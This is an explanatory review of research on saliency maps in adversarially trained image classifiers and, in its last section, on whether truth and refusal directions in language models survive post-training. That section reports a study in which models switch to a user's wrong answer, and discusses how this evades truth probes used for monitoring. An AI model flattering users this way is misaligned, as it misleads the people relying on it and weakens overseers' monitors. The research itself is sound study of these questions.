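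They tested the prediction on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, measuring sparsity by the Gini index, which is zero when all pixels have equal gradients and near 100% when a few pixels account for nearly all of the total gradient. The index rose from 46.5% for ordinary training to 56.7% at ε = 0.01 and 65.5% at ε = 0.10. Accuracy was 89.0%, 90.5% and 78.9% respectively, so it fell only at the larger ε. When they limited the attack patch by patch, which should darken whole patches of the map instead of single pixels, the index rose only to between 49% and 53%.

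An obvious alternative is to penalize the network's weights. Chalasani and colleagues compared the two methods, using integrated gradients for the maps. The table shows the increase in the Gini index on a scale from 0 to 1, with the loss of accuracy in percentage points in parentheses:

| Data | Model | Adversarial training | ‖·‖₁ penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.06 (0.8) | 0.004 (0.4) |
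| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.06 (4.7) | 0.008 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 0.081 (0.57) | 0.022 (1.51) |
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | 0.06 (2.5) | 0.06 (2.6) |
| Spambase | Logistic regression | 0.17 (0.9) | 0.15 (0.1) |

In logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to the weights, and the two methods do about equally well. In a deep network, the gradient at a pixel combines many weights along many paths and can be large even if most weights are zero. Only adversarial training acts directly on the gradient, which is probably why it does better on images.

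The approximation has limits, though, because training on two nearly equal objectives can still produce different networks. When Gong and colleagues added the gradient penalty to the ordinary loss and trained without attacks, the maps remained unstructured. They blamed the difficulty of optimizing such a loss.

### A theorem for networks with one hidden layer

The small-ε argument describes the loss of a given network but doesn't establish which network training will produce. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a result about the outcome for two-class problems and networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons:

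> f(x) = b₀ + Σ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

They analyzed a close relative of adversarial training that minimizes

> average loss + ε · V + λ · W

V is the average, over the training images, of the furthest an attack of size ε can push the output toward the wrong class, divided by ε. W is the usual weight decay penalty, half the sum of the squared weights aᵢ and wᵢ. This objective matches adversarial training exactly only for particular loss functions.

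The theorem concerns the limit in which the number of training images n and the number of neurons m grow without bound while ε and λ shrink to zero. Neither ε nor λ may shrink too fast, and their ratio λ/ε must approach a positive number α. One permitted choice is m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3). The loss must change at a bounded rate as the output changes, and the best classifier must do better than one that always gives the same output. Each class must have a continuous density, and the data must cover the whole input region. Some function with the lowest achievable expected loss must also have a finite weight cost, defined below.

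Given all this, a subsequence of the optimal networks converges, with probability one, to a function that has the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all such functions, it also minimizes

> E[ ‖∇f(x)‖₁ ] + α · B(f)

The Barron seminorm B(f) is the smallest weight decay penalty at which an infinitely wide network can represent f. The gradient term appears because f is approximately linear within a very small attack radius ε. As ε shrinks, the largest change the attack can make to the output, divided by ε, approaches ‖∇f(x)‖₁, as in the linear calculation. A Euclidean attack would give ‖∇f(x)‖₂ instead.

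For a linear classifier, the expression reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. In the two-pixel example, (1, 0) remains the best choice for any α below 4. Above 4, the weight decay is strong enough that the best choice uses the second pixel again.

In this limit, the gradient matters only for choosing between equally accurate functions. Lunk and colleagues illustrated this with points in a plane whose labels are random inside a central square, so any boundary through the square is equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a ragged boundary. Adversarial training with maximum-norm attacks produced a boundary that ran parallel to the axes, so only one coordinate mattered at each point along it. With Euclidean attacks, the boundary was roughly diagonal.

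The theorem doesn't guarantee that each map will be sparse. The penalty is averaged over images, so a function can also lower it by having zero gradient on most images and a large gradient near the boundary between classes. Sparse maps are expected for images near that boundary.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Lunk and colleagues trained networks with 4,096 hidden neurons to tell frogs from ships and measured the Hoyer sparsity of the gradients, which is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. The sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with their own objective.

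The same trend appeared in two standard deep classifiers, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. As ε increased, the average ‖∇f‖₁ fell and more of the gradient's entries lay below a fixed threshold. The threshold count is weaker evidence, because dividing every entry by ten would also raise it. Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on scale, also rose.

A further test on CIFAR-10 separated the effect of the norm from that of robustness. Training against Euclidean attacks made ResNet18 more robust and changed ‖∇f‖₁, but Hoyer sparsity hardly changed and even fell as the attacks grew stronger. We would expect this from the two-pixel example, where the Euclidean solution (0.96, 0.19) has the same proportions as the image and is no sparser. Weight decay had little effect. The Euclidean result is the strongest evidence that the sparsity comes from the maximum norm and not from robustness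 in general.

Two results fit the theory less well. Few of the ImageNet gradient entries were exactly zero, although most were extremely small. For a photograph of a hummingbird, the maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" also became sparser, but the theory covers the score of the correct class and would extend to other classes only if the classes overlapped enough in the data.

The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and assumes that training finds the best weights or comes very close. It also applies in the limit as ε approaches zero, whereas in practice ε is fixed and large enough to reduce accuracy. The ResNet experiments show the same pattern in deep networks but don't establish that it has the same cause.

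### Why the remaining gradient looks like a picture

Sparsity alone doesn't explain why the gradient traces an object, since a sparse gradient could still be a scatter of isolated dots. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation that starts by assuming that natural images occupy a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Some small changes to a photograph, such as a slight turn of a dog's head, stay on that surface, while others, such as adding static, lead off it.

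They call a model off-manifold robust if the following ratio is small:

> E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ]

Here u is random noise and u_off is the part that points off the manifold. For very small noise, the output changes by ∇f · u, and the ratio equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. When the ratio is near zero, the saliency map therefore consists almost entirely of changes that could turn one realistic image into another.

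The two-pixel example shows how an ordinary classifier can end up with a poor ratio. All its images lie on the line through the origin and (1, 0.2). Suppose training starts from the weights (−0.2, 1), which give every image a score of zero. Ordinary training only adds multiples of (1, 0.2) to these weights, so it reaches a margin of 1 at about (0.76, 1.19). The map then shows the faint second pixel as the more important one, because the weights still include the starting (−0.2, 1). That component has no effect on the score of any real image, but an attacker can exploit it, so adversarial training removes it.

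Srinivas and colleagues make a similar argument for deep networks, though they do not prove it. A penalty on the gradient applies equally in all directions, but the ordinary loss does not. The model has to respond to differences between real images, so reducing its sensitivity along the manifold lowers accuracy. Training should therefore reduce sensitivity off the manifold first, where this has little or no effect on accuracy.

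Staying on the manifold is not enough to explain why the map highlights the object, because realistic backgrounds also vary. Here they turn to the best possible classifier, one that knows the true distribution of images p(x|y) for every class y. Its gradient is

> ∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇ log p(x|j)

If the background is independent of the class, it contributes the same amount, d, to every gradient on the right. The probabilities p(j|x) add up to one, so the background's total contribution is d − d = 0. This leaves only the part of the image that carries information about the class.

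The best possible classifier isn't available for comparison, so Srinivas and colleagues used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. With it they estimated ∇ log p(x|y), the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class. They compared this estimate with the gradients of ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using LPIPS, a similarity measure that matches human judgments fairly well. To separate the two kinds of noise, they estimated the manifold around each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it.

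They found three regimes as they strengthened the robust training:

- Weak robustness: the classifier is accurate but still sensitive to off-manifold noise, and its gradients look like static.
- Bayes-aligned robustness: off-manifold sensitivity has fallen while on-manifold sensitivity has stayed about the same. The classifier is still accurate, and its gradients are most similar to those of the diffusion model.
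- Excessive robustness: the classifier also stops responding to changes along the manifold. Its accuracy drops sharply, and its gradients become less similar to those of the diffusion model again.

The same pattern appeared with adversarial training, a gradient penalty and training with random noise. Similarity and accuracy also fell for excessively robust models on a low-resolution version of ImageNet. More robustness therefore does not always make saliency maps clearer. In the two-pixel example, the extreme case is the blank map when ε is above 1.

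Another experiment used MNIST digits with an irrelevant letter "A" next to each one. Even an ordinary classifier was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training widened the gap considerably.

The measure of clarity is the weakest part of the evidence. The diffusion model's gradient is only a proxy for the best classifier's gradient, and LPIPS relies on the activations of another image classifier. Still, scoring every model by the same procedure is better than comparing a few chosen pictures.

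### Comparing the two explanations

In both explanations, attacks during training penalize every part of the gradient, so a robust model keeps only the parts that help it classify real images. Lunk and colleagues argue that which parts remain depends on the attack norm, while Srinivas and colleagues argue that it depends on the shape of the data.

The two-pixel example shows that these can conflict. The Euclidean solution (0.96, 0.19) points exactly along the line of images. For the maximum-norm solution (1, 0), about 4% of the gradient's squared length points off the line, because the sparse solution drops a pixel that varies in real images. Srinivas and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against Euclidean attacks and got clearer gradients, although Lunk and colleagues found no gain in sparsity from training against such attacks.

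Both accounts are incomplete. The ‖∇f‖₁ penalty would be the same if the map's pixels were shuffled at random, so it doesn't explain why the maps highlight edges or objects. The off-manifold account doesn't explain sparsity, and its central step, from robust training to off-manifold robustness, rests on experiments rather than proof. Neither account establishes whether the maps are more faithful or more stable. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi report in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) that adversarial training can improve one kind of stability and worsen another.

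### A different function, but not necessarily human reasoning

Adding the same function to every logit would change saliency maps drawn from the logits but not the network's predictions. Adversarial training does more than this, because the trained network gives different answers to attacked images. Lunk and colleagues drew their ImageNet maps from logits, so a shared function could account for some of what those maps show. But the linear calculation and its extension by Gong and colleagues concern the gradient of the loss, which a shared function can't affect.

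The difference between robust and ordinary networks also extends well beyond the attack radius. Tsipras and colleagues followed the loss gradient up to 40 units of Euclidean distance from an ImageNet photograph, although the attacks in training had gone only 1 unit. The result often looked like a picture of another class for robust networks, while for ordinary networks it looked like the original with noise.

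A clearer saliency map doesn't imply that the robust network reasons more like a person. A gradient shows which pixels the output is sensitive to, but not how the network combines them. The maximum-norm classifier in the two-pixel example ignores a pixel that predicts the label perfectly, which a person would have no reason to do. The argument that backgrounds cancel out also fails when the background predicts the class, which Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge often happens in large, varied collections of photographs. In that case, even the best possible classifier's saliency map would highlight the background.

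Gong and colleagues showed that the attack used in training can directly determine whether a saliency map looks human. Using records of where experts looked when identifying birds, they designed the attack to discourage gradients elsewhere. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency maps and in the gaze maps rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The new maps concentrated more on parts such as the head, as the experts' gaze did. But because the training rewarded this match, it is not independent evidence that the network identifies birds the way the experts do.

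## Whether the clearer saliency maps are more faithful and more stable

Clearer saliency maps are the usual reason for calling adversarially trained models more explainable. The argument rests on three premises:

- Robust models have clearer maps than ordinary ones.
- A clear map shows which pixels the model uses.
- The map holds steady when something irrelevant changes, such as faint noise in the image or the random seed used in training.

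Sparsity scores and comparisons with diffusion models support the claim that the saliency maps are clearer, at least at moderate attack strengths. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the maps are faithful or stable.

### Removing pixels from the image

In the deletion test, a model's output may change only because an image with missing pixels looks unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to avoid this problem:

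1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones, with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the map.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the existing network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images still reached 63.5%, so most of the first drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images rather than from lost information. With retraining, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random selection at identifying important pixels.

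However, the map is supposed to explain the original network, not the retrained one. If two parts of a picture carry the same information, the retrained network can use one when the other is missing. Its accuracy then holds up even if the original network used only the missing part.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* introduced ROAD (Remove and Debias) in 2022, a test that needs less compute because it skips the retraining. ROAD fills each missing pixel with an estimate from its neighbors plus a little noise, so the altered image differs less from the images the original network was trained on. The test ranked eight attribution methods in nearly the same order with and without retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first.

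In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi used ROAD to compare ordinary and adversarially trained models. The score is the average drop in a model's performance as the pixels its saliency map ranks highest are removed, so higher is better. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the score from 0.20 to 0.23 for plain gradients and from 0.42 to 0.49 for integrated gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the score fell by 0.01 for both methods. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it stayed at 0.13 for plain gradients and rose from 0.33 to 0.40 for integrated gradients.

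These results are mixed. As with the deletion test, even the gains could come from how each model reacts to altered pixels rather than from better maps.

Removal tests are also biased toward certain shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half the pixels at random from photographs of birds. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle, although neither method used any information about a model. Song and colleagues then blurred real saliency maps, which can't add information about the model. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. A robust model's map could score better for the same reason if its bright pixels form larger patches.

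### Comparing the top pixels with the bottom ones

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to compare ordinary and robust models. For each map they made two altered datasets, one that kept only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients and one that kept only the k% with the smallest. They trained new networks on both and took the difference:

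> DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average. The score is negative if the pixels the map ranks lowest predict the class better than those it ranks highest. Since the original models never process the altered images, how well they handle missing pixels can't affect the result.

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative when k was below about 40%. Ordinary networks with two hidden layers did better on photographs of house numbers, but no better than random on Fashion-MNIST. Robust models scored above zero on all four datasets, and the score grew with the attack strength ε. On CIFAR-10 with k = 20%, three other architectures scored about −5%, 2% and 1% after ordinary training and roughly 15% after adversarial training.

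The contrast also appeared when Shah and colleagues used the gradient of the loss, so a function added equally to every logit can't explain it. The contrast was less consistent without retraining. The ordinary and robust ResNets still differed, but both versions of the simpler networks scored above zero.

DiffROAR measures whether the highlighted pixels predict the class, which is not quite the same as whether the original model used them. Shah and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original. This assumption is harder to accept for robust models, because adversarial training is meant to change which features a network relies on.

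### Images with a known answer

To avoid this assumption, Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern unrelated to the class. Ordinary and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and setting the pattern to zero changed almost none of their predictions. A faithful saliency map should therefore highlight only the digit.

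The robust networks' maps highlighted only the digit, while the ordinary networks' maps also highlighted the pattern. Shah and colleagues suspected this happened because other images have a digit where the pattern was, an effect they call feature leakage. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the ordinary networks' maps highlighted only the digit. Five other attribution methods, including integrated gradients, showed the same leakage for ordinary networks but not for robust ones.

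In a simplified version, each input is a list of ten numbers. The label, +1 or −1, appears in one of the first five positions, and every other number is zero. A classifier can always be right by adding up the first five numbers, but its gradient is then 1 in all five positions and doesn't show where the label is. Shah and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes by the largest possible margin with equal gradients in these five positions.

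Now suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.35. If the label is +1, subtracting 0.35 from each of the five numbers lowers their sum to 1 − 1.75 = −0.75, and the classifier gets the label wrong. A network can resist this attack by ignoring any number between −0.35 and 0.35 and adding up only the excess. The attack lowers the label's number to 0.65, which still contributes 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and the other positions contribute nothing, so the answer is still right. On an unaltered input, the gradient of this network is 1 at the label's position and 0 everywhere else. The gradients of the robust networks that Shah and colleagues trained on such data also highlighted only that position.

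In this example, adversarial training changes the computation, and the clearer map correctly reflects the change. The ordinary network's map is also accurate about the gradient, because a small change in any of the five positions would change that network's score. Readers are misled only if they take the map to show where the evidence in this input lies, but that is how people usually read a saliency map.

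Gong and colleagues ran another test with a known answer, using synthetic images in which small details distinguish the classes. Adversarial training with maximum-norm attacks raised the share of highlighted pixels that belonged to those details from 16% to 31%, and the share of the details that were highlighted from 44% to 65%. Both tests support the claim that robust models' maps are more faithful, but the images are far simpler than photographs.

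### Gradients and decision boundaries

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) explain in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* why a gradient saliency map can be unfaithful. A linear classifier's gradient is perpendicular to the flat boundary between its classes, so it gives the most direct way to change the label. A ReLU network's boundary is made of many flat pieces, and the gradient at an image may be perpendicular to the extension of a piece that ends before it gets near the image, so the map can describe a boundary that isn't there.

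This can't go far wrong if the gradient changes slowly. Suppose that, near the image x, moving by some distance changes the gradient by at most λ times that distance. If x′ is the closest point on the boundary, then

> ‖gradient at x − gradient at x′‖ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖

Wang and colleagues estimated x′ with several kinds of adversarial attack and measured the left-hand side. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the average difference was 8.48 after ordinary training, 1.61 to 2.25 after training with maximum-norm attacks, and 0.41 after training with Euclidean attacks. For CIFAR-10, it fell from 59.9 to 1.23.

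Some of this fall may be due only to smaller gradients. Two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so the figures for ordinary networks must depend on the gradients' lengths, not just their directions. Halving every gradient would halve the difference without making the map point more accurately toward the boundary.

Wang and colleagues also measured the share of attribution that fell inside a box people drew around the object. The share rose from 0.47 to 0.60 for plain gradients and from 0.50 to 0.65 for integrated gradients. They caution that some boxes miss relevant objects and others are too large. A more basic problem is that a faithful map should fall outside the box whenever the model relies on the background.

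Changing the attribution method can produce some of the improvement without retraining the model. Wang and colleagues changed integrated gradients to start from the nearest boundary point instead of a black image. On the ordinary network, this raised the share of attributions inside the box that were positive from 0.51 to 0.87, more than the 0.65 that standard integrated gradients reached on the robust network. The change helped much less than adversarial training did on the share of attribution that fell inside the box, which rose only to 0.54, compared with 0.65 for the robust network.

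### Stability under small changes to the image

Bhusal and colleagues measured two kinds of stability. To measure stability to changes in the input, they added random noise to images, kept only the cases where the predicted class stayed the same, and compared the saliency maps of the original and noisy images using a standard measure of structural similarity. Adversarial training made the maps more similar on all three datasets.

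For the output side, they compared the change in the map with the change in the model's logits:

> instability = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

Here φ is the saliency map, z is the list of logits, and x′ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class. The division by φ(x) is separate for each pixel, and a small minimum value keeps the denominator from reaching zero. Adversarial training made this score worse on every dataset. The table gives the results for plain gradients, with ordinary training first and adversarial training second:

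| Data | Sparsity (Gini) | Output-side instability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 | 89.9% → 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 90.9% → 80.5% |
| ImageNette | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 | 96.3% → 70.8% |

Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the explanation can change noticeably while the logits barely move. The formula also allows a less worrying explanation, because it divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. If the same noise changes both models' maps by 10%, but changes the logits by 0.5 in the ordinary model and 0.2 in the robust one, the instability is 0.2 for the ordinary model and 0.5 for the robust one. The robust model scores worse in this example only because its logits are steadier, which is the aim of adversarial training.

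Sparsity could raise the score too. If a pixel's gradient goes from 0.001 to 0.002, the formula counts this as a 100% change, although nobody would see it in the picture. Sparse maps have many pixels with gradients this small. Correcting for both effects would show how much of the increase remains.

There is still a good reason why adversarial training might not make maps fully stable. For a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w · x), Bhusal and colleagues showed that

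> ‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

where H″ measures how sharply the function H bends. Stability thus depends on how fast the gradient changes as well as on its size. Adversarial training mainly discourages large gradients, and a small gradient can still change quickly relative to its size. Bhusal and colleagues therefore added a step that blurs the activations after an early layer. On Fashion-MNIST this lowered the instability from 13.12 to 11.77, still above the 11.03 of the ordinary model. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference (2.54 instead of 2.55).

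A stable map is also not always desirable. Shah and colleagues point out that a correct explanation of an unstable model has to be unstable too.

### Changing the seed or the attack strength

Retraining a model can also change its saliency maps. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained classifiers to tell melanoma from two kinds of harmless skin lesion. Maps of the same lesion differed noticeably between models that differed only in the random seed, which affected the order of the training images. A doctor could not tell from one of these maps which details came from the seed.

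Gong and colleagues compared adversarial and ordinary training more directly. They trained pairs of networks that differed in seed and in about 10% of their training images, then measured how similar each pair's saliency maps were. The maps were considerably more similar after adversarial training. The two findings are compatible, since robust models' maps can be more alike than ordinary models' maps and still differ in ways that matter for a diagnosis.

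The attack strength, ε, had a large effect on the maps in the skin-lesion study. For one image, the map at ε = 1 mostly highlighted hairs lying across the skin, while at higher values it highlighted the lesion. At ε = 4 the maps were fairly clear for three of the images shown but noisy for a fourth, and from about ε = 8 they were very noisy. The best value also depended on the explanation method. Grad-CAM's heatmap stayed on the lesion at ε = 1.5 but spread to the surrounding skin for other robust models. Another method, which covers patches of the image and records the drop in the predicted probability, worked best at ε = 4.5.

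Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that each image may have its own best ε. But each value of ε produces a different model, so choosing the clearest map for each image would mean using different models to explain different predictions. The map that highlights hairs might even be the most useful, if the model behind it relies on hairs.

Margeloiu and colleagues judged all these maps by eye. They considered tests based on altered images unsuitable for adversarially trained models.

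### Agreement with people

If clearer maps mean that a robust model looks at an image as a person does, its maps should match where people look. Gong and colleagues tested this with photographs of birds and records of experts' gaze. They trained networks with Euclidean attacks that made no use of the gaze records and compared the highest-scoring pixels in the saliency maps with those in the gaze maps:

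| Attack strength ε | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of top 5% of pixels | 33.4% | 32.9% | 33.5% | 34.2% | 31.8% |
| Overlap of top 10% of pixels | 41.8% | 41.1% | 40.9% | 42.1% | 39.8% |

The overlap hardly changed, and was lowest at the strongest attack. It rose substantially only when Gong and colleagues used the gaze records in training. They suggest that on complex images a network may rely on useful features that experts don't look at.

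People nevertheless prefer the maps of robust models. Bhusal and colleagues showed plain gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. For each image, the students saw maps from an ordinary model, an adversarially trained model, and an adversarially trained model with the added blurring step, without knowing which was which. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification. In a separate task, they chose which of the three maps was easiest to understand.

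| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The students often described the ordinary maps as too noisy and the adversarial ones as sharper but incomplete. Their ratings are good evidence that the adversarial maps are clearer, but the students could not check what the models had used to classify the images. A clear map can also make a model seem more reliable than it is. The students' trust in the classification rose by about a point, although the adversarially trained models made more mistakes on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 9.1% to 19.5%.

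### Whether the premises hold for the same model

The case for robust models depends on their maps being clear, faithful and stable, and stronger training doesn't necessarily improve all three. On ImageNette, Gong and colleagues found a DiffROAR score of 1.8% for ordinary training, 3.0% at ε = 0.01 and 2.0% at ε = 0.10, even though the maps kept getting sparser. With an attack limited patch by patch, the score fell to 0.4% at the highest strength, below the ordinary model's score. These results conflict with the steady rise Shah and colleagues saw. The two groups used different architectures and attacks, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

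Robust models' saliency maps are therefore clearer as measured by sparsity and people's ratings, but not by overlap with experts' gaze. The evidence that they are more faithful is strongest on images with a known answer. DiffROAR also supports this on photographs at moderate attack strengths, while ROAD gives mixed results that the models' different reactions to altered pixels could explain. The maps are more stable than those from ordinary training when random noise is added to the image or the seed changes. They are not more stable on the output-side measure, but this may be partly because it divides by the robust model's smaller logit changes.

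## Truthfulness and refusal directions before and after post-training

Researchers often study language models through directions in activation space, such as those for truth and refusal. If a direction found in a base model still works after post-training, a monitoring tool that relies on it may too. Du and colleagues concluded that the truth direction survives post-training and the refusal direction mostly doesn't. The evidence on truth is good, at least for simple statements, but the result for refusal depends on which post-trained model one tests.

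### Three tests of survival

A direction can survive training in three senses:

- Similar angle: the directions found separately in the two models have a high cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.
- Probe transfer: a probe fitted to the base model still classifies the post-trained model's activations correctly.
- Intervention transfer: adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations changes the output about as much as adding the post-trained model's own direction.

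These tests can disagree. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first carries the truth of a statement and has a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.01. Two probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of only 0.32, but they agree on almost every statement because the second coordinate typically changes the second probe's score by only 0.03. Adding the two vectors to the activations could still have different effects, because (1, 3) shifts the second coordinate by 300 standard deviations, and later layers may respond in ways they never do on ordinary text.

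Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a version of cosine similarity that accounts for this:

> cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / ( √(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so coordinates that barely vary have little effect on the result. In the example, the result is above 0.999. Ying and colleagues fitted truth probes to one dataset and tested them on another, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, and the corrected version explained 98%. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but effectively varied along fewer than 100.

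Even if the truthfulness directions before and after post-training are similar, a probe trained before post-training may not work afterward. If post-training adds the same vector to every activation, the difference between the means for true and false statements stays the same, but a probe with its old threshold might classify everything as true. A probe can also transfer when an intervention doesn't, because later layers may no longer use the information that the probe reads.

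Even a successful intervention doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and should decline when the image doesn't contain the answer. Adding one fixed direction per model raised the refusal rate by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points in all 21 combinations of model and condition, and worked better than adding random directions. The paper concludes that the direction gives some control over refusal, but not that the unmodified model uses it to represent uncertainty about the image.

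### Where the models store facts

Du and colleagues mainly compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's Instruct model, and Tulu-3-SFT, which a separate project made by fine-tuning the same base model. They repeated most of the experiments on Mistral-7B. The test statements were short and unambiguous, such as claims about which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. To check whether the results also held for facts covered in post-training, they extracted 100 facts from the Tulu fine-tuning data and wrote a false version of each.

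To find where a model stores a fact, they used activation patching on pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After copying one activation vector from the true statement into the run on the false one, they computed

> M = log[ P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") ]

They repeated this for every layer and token position. A high M means the replaced vector carried information that helps decide the answer. Averaging M over many pairs gave a map of the model, with high values mostly at the city, the country and the last token.

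The maps for the base and Instruct models had correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. For the base and SFT models, the lowest correlation was 0.979. These figures probably somewhat overstate how similar the models are. Before comparing two maps, Du and colleagues rescaled each to its own range, set the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to steps of 0.1. Rescaling hides differences in overall strength, and shared zeros raise the correlation. Individual entries still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps match closely in where the important activations are, but less closely in how much each one matters.

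In the Mistral family, the SFT model's correlation on negated translations was −0.08. That model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false statements, so almost any patch produced the expected answer and the test could not locate the facts.

Du and colleagues also patched activations from one model into another. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but patching in the other direction often failed. They concluded that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. The post-trained model's vectors may instead contain the fact in its old form along with other information that disrupts the base model.

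### The truth direction

For each model, Du and colleagues computed the difference-of-means truth direction t, in Llama from the activations of layer 12 at the last token. The directions for the base, SFT and Instruct models had high cosine similarities. To test probe transfer, they found t on five datasets and used it to classify statements in a sixth. The table gives the accuracy for each test dataset:

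| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06% | 94.65% | 95.91% |
| Spanish translations | 97.16% | 95.18% | 98.94% |
| Inventors | 92.72% | 88.73% | 92.18% |
| Animal classes | 97.20% | 98.75% | 96.46% |
| Element symbols | 92.02% | 96.18% | 95.13% |
| Scientific facts | 77.05% | 82.47% | 80.86% |

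The base model's probe beat the Instruct model's own probe on three of the six datasets and was at most 2.3 points behind on the others. On the cities dataset, it was far more accurate on the Instruct model than on the base model. Post-training may have moved true and false statements further apart along the probe's direction, or it may have shifted them so that the probe's threshold fell in a better place, but accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

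In the intervention test, they added or subtracted t to reverse the model's answer. The score is the change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) divided by the largest possible change. For example, raising this difference from −0.8 to 0.8 for a false statement moves it 1.6 out of a possible 1.8, for a score of 0.89. In the Instruct model, the base direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 depending on the dataset, always within 0.04 of the score for the Instruct model's own direction. The truth direction for simple statements therefore passed all three tests.

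Post-training also changes how confident a model is in its answers. Du and colleagues checked whether this came from "entropy neurons", which adjust the model's confidence but hardly affect which token ranks first. They identified ten in the last layer of each model. At least eight of the ten were the same before and after post-training, so these neurons probably don't explain the change.

### When the model goes along with a user's mistake

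A direction for simple truths may not cover every kind of falsehood. Ying and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again after a user claimed expertise and proposed an answer. They paired cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it didn't.

Next they trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested whether the probes could detect the sycophantic answers. The probes reached an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. In the chat versions they reached only 0.62 and 0.59, not much better than guessing. Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

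This is compatible with the results of Du and colleagues, who tested only whether the direction for plain statements stays in place. Post-training can leave that direction unchanged but move the representation of sycophantic answers away from it. A truth probe could then transfer almost perfectly on statements about cities but miss many sycophantic answers.

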